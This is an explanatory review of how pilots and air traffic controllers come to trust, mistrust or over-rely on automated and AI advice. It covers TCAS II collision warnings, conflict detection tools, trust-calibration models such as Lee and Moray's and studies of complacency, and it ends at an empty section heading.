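# Mistrust, complacency and inconsistent reliance when pilots and air traffic controllers work with AI advice

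## How pilots and controllers work with automated advice

Pilots and air traffic controllers use computer systems that warn of danger, predict traffic movements and recommend actions. Because a person usually has to act on this advice before it has any effect, its value depends on both the system's performance and the person's response. Someone who accepts every recommendation will eventually carry out a bad one, but ignoring the system means losing its good advice too. Human-factors researchers, who study how people and equipment work together, have examined this problem for decades, mostly with automation that follows instructions written by programmers. Systems that learn from data are now reaching the cockpit too. Siff (2026), in *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, found more than a dozen companies developing AI products for aircraft, including a vision-based hazard detector to help pilots avoid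 collisions.

### Three tasks

When bad weather closes an airliner's destination during the flight, the crew has to pick another airport. A European research project called HAIKU has built a prototype assistant for this job. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) describes the many factors the assistant takes into account, including runway length against the category of aircraft, fuel on board against distance, and passengers' onward connections. The crew can discuss the options with the assistant and remains in charge throughout. They have to judge whether the proposed airport is the best one that day, using information the assistant may lack, such as a worsening forecast or a sick passenger. They normally have some minutes to decide, and they can look up much of the same information themselves.

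Controllers have to resolve conflicts, in which two aircraft are on course to pass closer together than the rules allow. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) describes how software can help by highlighting the two aircraft and greying out the rest. The software can also use their positions, headings and speeds to compute how long they have until they meet, give the conflict a priority score based on that time, and suggest a solution. The controller must decide whether the conflict is real, which aircraft to move, and whether to turn it, change its level or slow it down, without creating a conflict with a third aircraft. Even a sound instruction may fail because the pilot cannot comply or carries it out incorrectly.

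The Council also wrote that controllers are bad at noticing rare and unexpected events, predicting where aircraft will be and when, and holding a lot in working memory. Conflict software takes over much of the predicting and remembering, but the controller still has to notice when the software fails, which in a good system is rare and unexpected.

Collision warnings allow much less time. Most airliners carry TCAS II, the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System, which works independently of air traffic control and acts when the normal means of keeping aircraft apart have failed. A European Union (2025) regulation requires TCAS II or a newer system, ACAS Xa, on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms or may carry more than 19 passengers. According to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, the system tracks nearby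 aircraft from their transponder replies and works out which ones pose a risk. It measures the danger in time rather than distance. The simplest form of this calculation, which the American scientist John Morrel proposed in 1956, divides the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed. Two aircraft five nautical miles apart and closing at 500 knots would have 36 seconds before they met.

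TCAS II issues two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory helps the pilots look for the other aircraft and get ready. A resolution advisory gives them a manoeuvre, as a range of vertical speeds to fly, and usually comes 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. Pilots should begin to respond within about five seconds. *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM*, by EUROCONTROL and IATA, the airlines' trade association, advises the crew to disengage the autopilot, follow the advisory smoothly and promptly, notify the controller, and return to the assigned level once the system announces that the conflict is over.

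*SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, a rule published by the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, requires pilots to follow a collision-avoidance advisory at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must follow it even if it conflicts with the controller's instructions. Once told of the advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that it is clear of the conflict. According to guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond to an advisory "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

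EUROCONTROL (2002) reported a case that shows why such a rule is needed. An ATR 72 turboprop and a Boeing 737 were flying towards each other in cloud at about 7,000 feet. The controller was busy with another conflict and did not tell the 737 to descend until the aircraft were slightly less than five nautical miles apart. A few seconds later, the collision avoidance systems on both aircraft issued advisories. The ATR's advisory was to descend. Because two such systems coordinate their advice so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends, the 737's advisory must have been to climb, the opposite of what the controller had just told its crew. Neither crew could see the other aircraft, so neither could independently check which source was right. According to EUROCONTROL, only one aircraft gets an advisory in 80% of encounters, which leaves the other crew with only the controller to go by.

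### Four stages at which automation can help

Researchers commonly divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A system can do a great deal at one stage and nothing at another.

| Stage | Diversion airport | Conflict between two aircraft | Collision warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering information | Collects data on weather, runways, fuel and connections | Collects positions and highlights the relevant pair | Receives transponder replies |
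| Analysing it | Compares airports on many factors | Computes time until the aircraft meet | Computes time to closest approach |
| Recommending or deciding | Proposes an airport | Proposes a turn, level or speed | Gives a range of vertical speeds |
| Acting | Crew changes the route | Controller speaks the instruction or sends it by data link | Crew flies the manoeuvre |

The National Research Council used slightly broader stages than later models, which separated gathering from analysis. It rated the deciding stage on a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto, and at level 10 the computer acts alone and ignores the human. The Council recommended lower levels for decisions with uncertain or risky consequences.

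TCAS II and a diversion assistant that names one airport are both at level 4 on the scale, but a crew may dispute the diversion advice for ten minutes and must obey TCAS II within seconds. The scale measures how much the computer does, not how much time, evidence and permission the human has to disagree. Those differ between tasks at least as much as the technology does, so a habit such as stopping to verify advice can be sensible in one task and dangerous in another.

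The stage being automated also affects which errors a person can catch. If a tool recommends a poor turn, a controller who can still see all the traffic can use the display to spot the problem. But if the tool has wrongly filtered out an aircraft at the information-gathering stage, checking the recommendation against the display will not reveal the error, because the display does not show that aircraft.

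### Written rules and learned models

In a rule-based system, programmers specify what the machine does for each input. Even if the code is complicated, the same inputs produce the same behaviour, and a specialist can trace why. A learned system gets its behaviour from data. Developers choose a type of model and a training procedure, which adjusts the model until its outputs fit the examples, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* notes that deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units, can produce solutions that people would probably never have thought of.

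The same property makes the advice hard to judge. The paper argues that no amount of classroom training would let pilots understand how such a system reached its answer, unless the designers add a layer that explains it. A pilot who cannot understand the reasoning must either trust the system or reject its advice.

Rule-based systems can also be opaque to pilots, few of whom could reproduce the calculations in TCAS II during an encounter. And pilots can check some advice from a learned system without knowing how it was produced, for example by comparing a proposed diversion airport against fuel and weather. But a rule-based system has a manual that states when it will alert and what it cannot detect. TCAS II, for instance, cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. Such limits are harder to document for a learned system, because its weak spots depend on which situations the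 training data covered, and its developers may not know all of them. Experiments with AI advice are needed to establish how much of the older research applies.

### Hits, misses, false alarms and base rates

When there is a real danger, a warning system scores a hit if it gives an alert and a miss if it doesn't. An alert when there is no danger is a false alarm. A correct rejection, by far the most common outcome, is when there is no danger and no alert. Designers can reduce misses by making the system more sensitive, but this produces more false alarms.

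How often an alert turns out to be right also depends on the base rate, which is how frequent the danger is in the first place. Take an invented system that catches 99% of real conflicts and raises a false alarm in only 1% of harmless situations. Let one situation in 1,000 be a real conflict. In 100,000 situations there are 100 conflicts, of which the system catches 99. It also raises 999 false alarms in the 99,900 harmless ones. In general, the chance that an alert is true is

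hit rate × base rate ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)),

and here it comes to 99 out of 1,098, or about 9%. The system's silence, meanwhile, is wrong only once in nearly 99,000 times. People who work with it will learn from experience that its alarms are mostly nothing and that its silence is safe, and on average they will be correct. The one missed conflict and the 99 real alarms are where these lessons do harm.

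In the late 1960s and early 1970s, according to EUROCONTROL, several manufacturers built prototype collision avoidance equipment that worked properly in staged encounters. Engineers then concluded that in normal airline service the same equipment would produce a high rate of unnecessary alarms around busy airports and lose the confidence of crews. Staged encounters are set up to be dangerous, but around a busy airport many aircraft pass near each other and almost none are about to collide.

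### Use, misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's dealings with automation into categories that researchers have relied on since. Use means that an operator voluntarily switches automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, and they named false alarms as a common cause, often because designers had set the sensitivity without considering the base rate. (They had a further category, abuse, for designers and managers who automate a function without regard for the people who will have to work with it.)

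Reliance here is the behaviour of letting a system's output, or its silence, determine what one does. One form is compliance, as when a pilot climbs in response to a "climb" advisory. The other is reliance on silence, which many papers simply call "reliance", as when a controller leaves two aircraft alone because no alert has appeared. Either form can be excessive or insufficient.

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failure rate and the stakes call for. Automation bias is the use of automated advice instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, treat the two as related causes of misuse that tend to grow when people have a lot to do.

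Mistrust is an attitude in which someone trusts a system less than its performance warrants. It often leads to disuse, but not always. Drnec and colleagues cite operators who reported high trust but still chose to work by hand, and others who reported low trust but relied on poor automation, particularly under heavy workload. A trust questionnaire is therefore a weak predictor of how someone will respond to the next recommendation.

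Inconsistent reliance means following and rejecting advice in a pattern that does not match the quality of the advice. For example, a controller might receive ten recommendations for resolving conflicts, eight right and two wrong, and reject only two of the right ones. The controller would then have accepted six of the eight right recommendations (75%) and both wrong ones (100%). The totals alone would look ideal, because the controller accepted 80% of the recommendations and 80% were right.

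Suppose a controller receives ten pieces of advice, accepts the two bad ones and rejects two of the good ones. The term "misuse" covers only the wrong acceptances, and "disuse" covers only the wrong rejections. The usual remedies of raising or lowering trust also fail. If the controller's trust rises until all ten are accepted, the two bad instructions still reach the pilots. If it falls, the controller rejects more good advice and may still accept the bad advice. The controller lacks discrimination, the degree to which a person accepts right advice more often than wrong advice. Researchers cannot measure discrimination if they record only how often people accept advice.

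### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

To test whether people catch an automated system's failures or follow its bad advice, experimenters have to make the system go wrong at known times. That is hard to arrange in real aircraft, and few laboratories have enough trained pilots to do it in full simulators. Much of the research therefore uses a NASA computer program that Comstock and Arnegard (1992) introduced in *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery for Human Operator Workload and Strategic Behavior Research*. It puts several simplified flight tasks on one screen, and people who have never flown can learn them.

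The participant does four things at once:

- **Monitoring.** A green light should stay on, a red light should stay off, and four pointers should hover around the middle of their scales. The participant presses a key when one of these goes wrong. If nobody reacts, the fault disappears after a set time and counts as missed.
- **Tracking.** With a joystick, the participant keeps a drifting target inside a box at the centre of a window. An automatic mode can take this over, as an autopilot would.
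- **Communications.** A recorded voice addresses various aircraft. The participant must pick out the messages for call sign NGT504 and retune the right radio.
- **Fuel management.** Two tanks drain steadily, by default at 800 units a minute. The participant tries to hold each at 2,500 units by switching eight pumps on and off, and pumps sometimes fail.

Another window shows when tracking and radio work are due over the next eight minutes. The experimenter can also freeze the screen and ask for ratings of mental demand, effort, frustration and other aspects of workload.

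In the original program, automation could take over tracking and fuel management but not the monitoring of lights and gauges. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024) traces how other teams adapted the program. In 1993 Parasuraman and colleagues dropped the radio task and changed the software so that it could automate each of the other three. An experimenter could then automate the gauge monitoring, make the automation miss some faults, and count how many of them the person caught. OpenMATB, a free version from 2020, does not suit this kind of study because, although it can automate all four tasks, it has no setting for how reliable the automation is.

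The experimental control that makes the battery useful also limits what its results can show about a cockpit. To get enough faults to count in a session of about an hour, an experimenter has to script them far more often than a working crew would meet them. Drnec and colleagues also point out that trust matters only where the user has something at risk, and participants who let a tank run dry lose only a few points.

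## What trust in an automated adviser is and how it develops

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable to it. Researchers still cite this definition.

Earlier writers had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or the state of being at risk. Lee and See defined it as an attitude to distinguish it from what people do. They borrowed a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Stated trust predicts behaviour poorly, partly because circumstances can stop people from acting on their intentions. A controller may believe that the conflict software has been right all week, feel comfortable with it, and intend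 to take its next suggestion, but then not take it because entering the instruction would take longer than speaking it.

Trustworthiness is how well a system actually performs its task under the current conditions. Users' trust can quickly stop matching the system's performance. For example, a software update can make a tool better or worse overnight, while its users start the next shift with the trust they had the day before.

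### What people base their trust on

Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including its record so far. Process is how it works, and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is what the designers built it for, and whether the person is using it for that.

A pilot who has never received a collision-avoidance advisory in flight has no personal experience of how well the system performs, so their trust has to come from training, which explains roughly how the system works and what it is for. A controller who uses a conflict detection tool every day has plenty of evidence about its performance but may know little about how it works.

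People also infer one ground for trust from another. Someone who watches a tool succeed for a month may conclude that its method is sound, and someone who knows the method may predict where it will fail. According to Lee and See, trust can be quite stable when it rests on several grounds but volatile when it rests on only one. If so, trust in learned systems should be easier to upset than trust in rule-based ones, because users know so little about how learned systems work.

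Lee and See argue that people judge an automated adviser by its category and reputation as well as by weighing evidence, and that feelings influence reasoning about trust more than the reverse. They cite a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller in which false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the delay.

Hoff and Bashir proposed another way to divide trust in 2015, after a systematic review of experiments. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which culture, age, gender and personality influence. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as how busy the person is and how risky the task looks. Learned trust comes from what the person has heard about a system and from using it.

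A pilot may trust a diversion assistant more or less on a quiet night than on a crowded, stormy evening, without having learned anything new about it. Trust also differs between groups. Lee and See cite a 1996 study by Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. Studies of student volunteers may therefore underestimate how much professionals initially trust a system.

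### Calibration

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's trustworthiness. Overtrust is trust above what the system's performance warrants, and mistrust is the opposite. A person's trust can be right on average and still be of little use, so Lee and See add two properties.

Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in a system's capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Trust also varies in specificity, which can be functional or temporal. A person with high functional specificity trusts some parts or modes of a system more than others. A person with high temporal specificity adjusts their trust as conditions change from moment to moment.

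In an invented example, a conflict detection tool is right in 95% of cases when both aircraft are flying level and in 60% when one of them is climbing. Four-fifths of cases involve level flight, so the tool is right 88% of the time overall. A controller who puts 88% trust in the tool in every case is perfectly calibrated overall, but trusts it too much when an aircraft is climbing, which is when the tool most needs checking, and slightly too little when both are flying level. Because the controller's trust is the same in every case, it doesn't help in telling good advice from bad.

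Researchers cannot tell whether participants' trust matched a system's performance in different situations if they ask about trust only once, at the end of the study. They need trust ratings for each situation and a record of how the system actually performed in it.

### First expectations and first errors

People have some level of trust in a system before they have seen it do anything. In 1987 Muir, one of the first researchers to propose a theory of trust in machines, argued that it would develop much as trust between people does, based first on predictability, then on dependability, and finally on faith. When Muir and Moray tested this in 1996 with a simulated pasteurisation plant, they found the reverse order, with operators starting from faith. Lee and See's explanation is that the operators had read a description of what the automation was for but had not yet seen it run.

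That result has not replicated well. Long, Lee and colleagues had already failed once to reproduce the faith-first sequence when they reprogrammed the plant and ran two more experiments, which did not support it either (*Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith*, 2022). Lee and See's more modest claim, that people use whatever information they have at the time, does not depend on any fixed order.

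People often trust automation too much at first. Lee and See cite 2002 work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people expected automation to perform perfectly and stopped using it when they found that it did not. With that expectation, a single error can sharply reduce trust, because someone who thinks a tool is never wrong has to give up that belief at the first mistake and may have no other estimate to fall back on. Someone who thinks the tool is right about nine times in ten can see a mistake and keep roughly the same estimate.

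How much an error reduces trust can depend on how easy the problem looks to the user. In 2006 Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson gave people an automated aid for spotting targets. Participants whose aid failed on targets they could easily see went on to trust it less and disagree with it more on the difficult ones. A colleague who cannot do the easy cases probably cannot do the hard ones, but this inference is less safe with software, because what is easy for a program may be quite different from what is easy for a person. For example, a program can compute the closest approach of forty aircraft and still misread a situation that any trainee would recognise.

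Early errors have a lasting effect. In work from 1998 that Lee and See review, Fox and Boehm-Davis found that trust was more resilient when reliability started high and declined than when it started low and improved. People who began with a poor system trusted and relied on it less, even after it improved.

Trust also depends on predictability. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large, constant one. An operator can compensate for a pump that always delivers 20% too little. Drnec and colleagues report that most people keep using, and benefiting from, automation that errs up to about 30% of the time, as long as the rate is steady and the errors are predictable. Lee and See found estimates of 90%, 70% and 60% for the reliability below which trust collapses, a spread too wide for any single figure to serve as a design target.

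Not every sharp fall in trust comes from expecting machines to be perfect. In a 2000 study by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, people handed over control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another person. The same controller ran the pump in both cases, and trust fell quickly in both when performance declined.

### Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant

The best-known measurements of trust over time come from John Lee and Neville Moray. Their participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could control its pumps and heater by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. The researchers introduced faults that made a pump deliver a different amount from the one set, and asked participants to rate their trust. Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), which Moray supervised, reports four experiments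 on this plant.

In the first, which Lee and Moray also published in 1992, both temporary and continuing faults affected trust over several trials. They fitted an equation to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give it in a form that works out as follows:

trust now = 0.570 × previous trust − 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × previous fault + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × previous performance

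Trust is scored from 1 to 10 and performance from 0 to 100. Lee and Moray coded the size of a fault from 1 to 4, for average deviations of 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%. They found that including values from more than one step back made no useful difference.

If a 20% fault lasts for one trial and lowers performance by ten points, the equation gives an immediate fall in trust of 2.1 points. On the next trial, with the fault gone, trust is still about 0.5 points below where it would have been, and on the two trials after that it is 0.3 and 0.15 points below. If the fault continues instead, trust is down 2.1 points on the first trial, 2.6 on the second and 2.8 on the third, and it levels off about 3.2 points down. Trust has inertia, so the rating at any moment partly reflects earlier events.

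The equation also has separate terms for the fault and for performance, so a fault lowers trust even if the operator keeps production up. Muir and Moray likewise found that any sign of incompetence in their plant's automation reduced trust, even when it had no effect on overall output. However, the loss of trust did not spread to independent parts of the system, which suggests that people can achieve some functional specificity in their trust without being taught to.

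In the equation, trust always returns to its old level once a fault is over, but Lee and See cite the same 1992 experiment as evidence that trust may not recover fully. The equation also has no term for people adapting to a permanent fault, though Lee and See report that trust can start to rise again once they do.

Raeth and Reising, who worked on US Air Force cockpits, tried to adapt the equation to fighter pilots. They added a factor for danger and had to invent a code for total failure, because the faults in the original study stopped at 35%. Their curves for experienced and inexperienced pilots are computer predictions that aren't based on pilots' ratings. The participants in the original study were inexperienced operators of a slow-moving plant where nobody could get hurt.

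#### Trust compared with self-confidence

In their second experiment, published in 1994, Lee and Moray studied what makes people switch between automatic and manual control. Participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. They found, as Pak (2016) summarizes in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, that people whose confidence in doing a task exceeds their trust in the automation will often not use it.

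A person can reject a system without having lost any trust in it, if they trust their own judgement more. A controller with twenty years in a sector may do this even with a new tool they trust quite highly. A recently qualified colleague, with less confidence in their own judgement, could rely on the same tool. Lee and See describe a driving study in which errors by a navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among people in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one.

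Self-confidence can be miscalibrated too. In a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens, participants had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

Lee's statistical model of the second experiment accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the three automatic controllers, and a third experiment with different faults gave similar support. Trust and self-confidence explain only part of these high figures, because the model also included each person's bias towards automatic or manual control. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) reports that it included each person's previous use of the automation as well. Someone who used automatic control on the last trial will probably use it on the next one, whatever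 the reason.

Gao and Lee turned the idea into a model of individual decisions. Trust drifts towards the person's current belief about the machine's capability, and self-confidence drifts towards their current belief about the capability of manual control. Subtracting self-confidence from trust gives the person's preference for automation. The person switches to automation only when this preference rises above a threshold, and to manual control only when it falls below the negative of that threshold, which was 0.27 in the fitted model. An operator whose trust is steady at 0.6 would therefore keep the automation on until self-confidence rose above 0.87, and after switching to manual would not go back until self-confidence fell below 0.33.

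Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who each ran a pasteurisation plant for 38 four-minute trials over three days. Faults of growing size affected either the automatic or the manual control. Within a trial, people used one mode almost exclusively, which is what a threshold would produce. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance across four conditions. But Gao and Lee had chosen some of its settings to fit these same data, so the result shows that the model can describe such behaviour but is weaker evidence that it would predict new behaviour.

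All these participants were deciding whether to delegate a task. A pilot who receives a recommendation faces a somewhat different choice, because the advice comes without being requested and applies to one case. Trust and self-confidence probably matter there too, but the numbers for delegation should not be applied to advice.

### Gains, losses and recovery in an invented example

The following rule is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any experiment. Trust lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5. Each success closes 5% of the gap between current trust and 1. Each failure removes 30% of current trust.

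| Event | Trust afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Start | 0.50 |
| One success | 0.525 |
| Ten successes in all | 0.70 |
| Then one failure | 0.49 |
| Then ten more successes | 0.69 |
| Then an eleventh | 0.71 |

One failure cancels the trust gained from ten successes, and it takes eleven more successes to restore it. As trust rises, each success adds less because there is less room for trust to grow, while each failure removes a larger absolute amount.

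The rule has a consequence that is harder to see from the table. If a system is right with probability p, trust will eventually settle around an average of

p ÷ (p + 6 × (1 − p)),

where 6 is the ratio of the 30% loss to the 5% gain. For a system that is right 90% of the time, this comes to 0.60. For one that is right 99% of the time, it is 0.94. If trust and reliability can be read on the same scale, a person who followed this rule would permanently mistrust both systems, and by much more in the case of the 90% one. More experience would not help. The person would have seen hundreds of accurate results and would have given each failure six times the weight of a success.

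Fox and Boehm-Davis found that a bad start had lasting effects, but under the rule a late failure lowers final trust more than an early one. Trust ends at 0.61 when the failure comes before the ten successes and at 0.49 when it comes after them.

The conflict disappears once the person's decision whether to use the system is included. Suppose the person switches the system off whenever trust is below 0.4, and can see how well it performs only while it is on. A failure on the first occasion lowers trust to 0.35, so the person switches the system off, sees none of the successes that would have followed, and stays at 0.35 indefinitely. If the same failure comes after ten successes, it leaves trust at 0.49, so the system stays on and trust recovers.

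Lee and See describe this loop and suggest that it may explain why trust varies so much between people. Two operators with slightly different initial trust can end up with very different levels of trust because one tries the automation and the other does not. The loop can also keep trust growing, because people monitor trusted automation less and so may miss its occasional faults.

The strength of the loop depends on what a person can see without using the system. Gao and Lee contrast a radar, whose output controllers can observe even when they do not accept it, with a photocopier's automatic sorter, whose ability people can observe only by using it. Recommendations fall somewhere between the two. A controller who rejects a proposed turn can still judge whether it was sensible, but will never find out what would have happened if the aircraft had turned.

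### How UK controllers learn the limits of their tools

Controllers use the same tools for years and talk to each other about them, whereas laboratory participants get to know a system over hours or days. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed controllers at work in two UK operations rooms, watched trainees in simulators, and recorded discussions with 12 controllers and with instructors. The study is part of Project Bluebird, in which the air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute are developing AI agents for air traffic control, but it covers the tools that controllers have now, including software that predicts conflicts.

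One controller recalled a tool that showed many potential conflicts when the controller wanted to climb an aircraft. At least half of them were never conflicts, and the controller had to get "good at weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another said that 90% of what a tool did was "spot on" but that the rest called for caution, in situations where the controller had "been caught out" before. Both controllers trusted their tools more in some situations than in others. Procter and Rouncefield call this pattern a trust contour, by analogy with a map. A tool deserves more trust in some regions than in others, and a competent controller knows where the boundaries are. In Lee and See's terms, this is trust with high specificity.

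Controllers also learn about a tool from each other. They work in watches, groups of staff who follow the same shift pattern, and members of a watch pass on tips and notice each other's shortcuts. Different watches come to use the same equipment somewhat differently. Sharing experience makes learning faster, since one person's bad experience can warn the others. It could also spread a mistaken belief about a tool through a whole watch, as gossip about false alarms changed people's responses in the laboratory.

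Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, describe what controllers do when they are in doubt. Controllers recognise edge cases, the unusual situations in which a tool's answer needs checking, from their own experience or from colleagues. They use their understanding of how the tool works and compare its output with that of other tools. They are also trained never to rely solely on tools when making a decision.

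The two papers are good evidence that controllers think about their tools in this way, but they do not measure how accurate the controllers' judgments are. A controller who dismisses half of a tool's alerts as spurious may be right nearly every time or may occasionally dismiss a real conflict. Neither observation nor interviews with 12 people can establish how often this happens. Comparing dismissed alerts with recorded flight paths would help.

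Experience also has to come with feedback. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 members of the UK public assess an AI system that judged whether photographs of skin lesions showed melanoma. Each participant saw 15 cases, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the result. Their trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is not very surprising, since they were not doctors and were not told the correct diagnoses. A controller, by contrast, usually sees within minutes whether two aircraft would have come close.

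Ventura and colleagues warned some participants beforehand that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the system's answer a great deal, even though the lesion was the same. These participants' judgements of individual cases were better calibrated than those of other participants, but their overall trust in the system was not reliably better calibrated. This suggests telling air traffic controllers about an AI tool's specific weaknesses at the start, so that they do not have to discover all of them through the tool's errors.

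### Whether calibration is too narrow an aim

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object to researchers making calibration the main goal for AI advice of all kinds. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in a foggy trail with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker follows the advice, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and is injured. The tool was trustworthy about distance, and the hiker's trust matched its trustworthiness. But the hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience, options that never came up in the exchange.

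Benk and Sokol's argument depends on decision theory's distinction between small-world and large-world problems. In a small-world problem, people know the possible states and outcomes, or could in principle list them. In a large-world problem, they do not know all the options or consequences, and may not be sure what they want. Calibrating trust requires a correct answer to judge the system against, a stable standard, and a fixed set of choices, and large-world problems may lack all three. Benk and Sokol add that advice can change what a person wants, which changes the standard. They suggest that AI tools also help people decide how to approach a decision and what its goals are.

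One reply is that calibration only needs a better formal definition, such as the one Guo and colleagues gave in 2024 using statistical decision theory. Benk and Sokol answer that this definition assumes known values for every outcome and an optimal choice to compare against, so it works only after someone has settled what the problem is. Their own proposal would judge a decision by how well the person framed it and chose a strategy. They concede that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success on those grounds.

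The objection is weak for collision warnings and conflict detection, because whether two aircraft will pass too close has a definite answer. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is valuable for such problems.

Choosing a diversion airport is a more open question. If a passenger falls ill, the crew may have to decide whether reaching the nearest hospital now matters more than everything else, and they can never find out how the flight would have gone at their second-choice airport. But parts of the advice still have right answers. The crew can check whether the runway is long enough and compare the fuel estimate with the fuel used. They can calibrate their trust in those parts separately, and decide for themselves what the diversion is meant to achieve.

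## Complacency: checking too little

A controller who trusts a conflict tool as much as it deserves still has to decide how often to check its answers. Complacency is checking too rarely. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, found that researchers' definitions vary but generally have three parts: a person is monitoring an automated system, monitors it less often than some optimal or normal rate, and performs worse as a result.

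In everyday aviation use, complacency is a state of mind. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online safety reference, defines it as self-satisfaction combined with unawareness of danger. Researchers instead define it by behaviour, as checking too little. By their definition, an anxious controller who is too busy with fifteen aircraft to check the conflict tool's workings may be complacent, while a self-satisfied colleague who makes every check on time is not. Applying this definition also requires a standard for how much checking is enough, which many studies do not set.

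### The 1993 experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that automation can make people complacent. Participants completed four half-hour sessions on the researchers' modified version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. They manually kept a target in its box and balanced fuel tanks while an automatic routine monitored gauges and dealt with most of the faults. Participants had to notice and respond to any faults the routine missed.

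For some participants, the automated monitoring routine caught either 14 of every 16 faults throughout or 9 of every 16 throughout. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes of automated monitoring, participants with constant reliability caught about 33% of the faults that the routine missed, compared with about 82% for those whose routine kept changing.

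Parasuraman and colleagues then ran a second experiment, bringing the total to 40 participants, in which watching the gauges was the only task. Participants caught the faults that the routine missed very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was or whether its reliability changed. So neither boredom with the gauges nor an inability to see the faults can explain why people missed them in the first experiment, when they had other tasks to do.

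Reliability does not fully explain why people in the experiment stopped watching the machine, because some participants in the constant condition had a routine that missed almost half of all faults. They can hardly have thought it was reliable, but there was no change in its performance to draw their attention back to the gauges.

Real warning systems miss far fewer faults than this routine did, so their users have fewer reminders to check them but also less need to. The experiment shows that constant reliability lowers detection when people are busy, but not how often a pilot should check a system that fails once in several years.

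### What later studies added

Merritt and colleagues also review work in which people caught more of an automated system's failures when the system was less reliable. But even with poor automation, they caught fewer failures than people who did the whole monitoring task by hand. Complacency was also more likely when the system gave no explanation for its behaviour, and people who reported more trust in a system monitored it less effectively.

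Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. The evidence on experts includes a 2001 study by Galster and Parasuraman of general aviation pilots qualified to fly on instruments, and a 2005 study by Metzger and Parasuraman of air traffic controllers. In the 2005 study, controllers who missed a mistake by their conflict detection aid had looked at the radar display less than those who noticed it.

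Airline pilots are aware of the problem. *Trust but Verify* (Bhana, 2010) surveyed 273 pilots at a major US airline, about 4.5% of its pilots, on how they deal with automation. Many had developed habits to keep themselves checking. They read each mode change aloud, asked the other pilot to confirm what they had programmed, or compared the computer's arrival times and fuel figures with their own. One treated the automation like a student pilot, and another always assumed it would fail to level off at the selected altitude.

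Bhana describes this as deliberate mistrust, which directs a pilot's attention towards the system. It is an odd remedy, since the pilot has to treat the equipment as less reliable than its record suggests. Some pilots instead reduced what they had to monitor by switching off the autopilot and flying by hand when programming the automation became too much work. Bhana's explanation is that experienced pilots fly by hand almost without thinking, whereas reading and interpreting a display takes conscious effort, so people under pressure are tempted to skip the reading and assume that all is well.

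These are the pilots' own accounts of what they do. But one respondent, who examined other crews and had 36 years of experience in jets, wrote that most of the pilots he flew with did not back up the automation with basic instrument data. His account and theirs could both be true if the more careful pilots were also more likely to write about their methods, though a survey cannot show how often pilots check.

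### Where the attention goes

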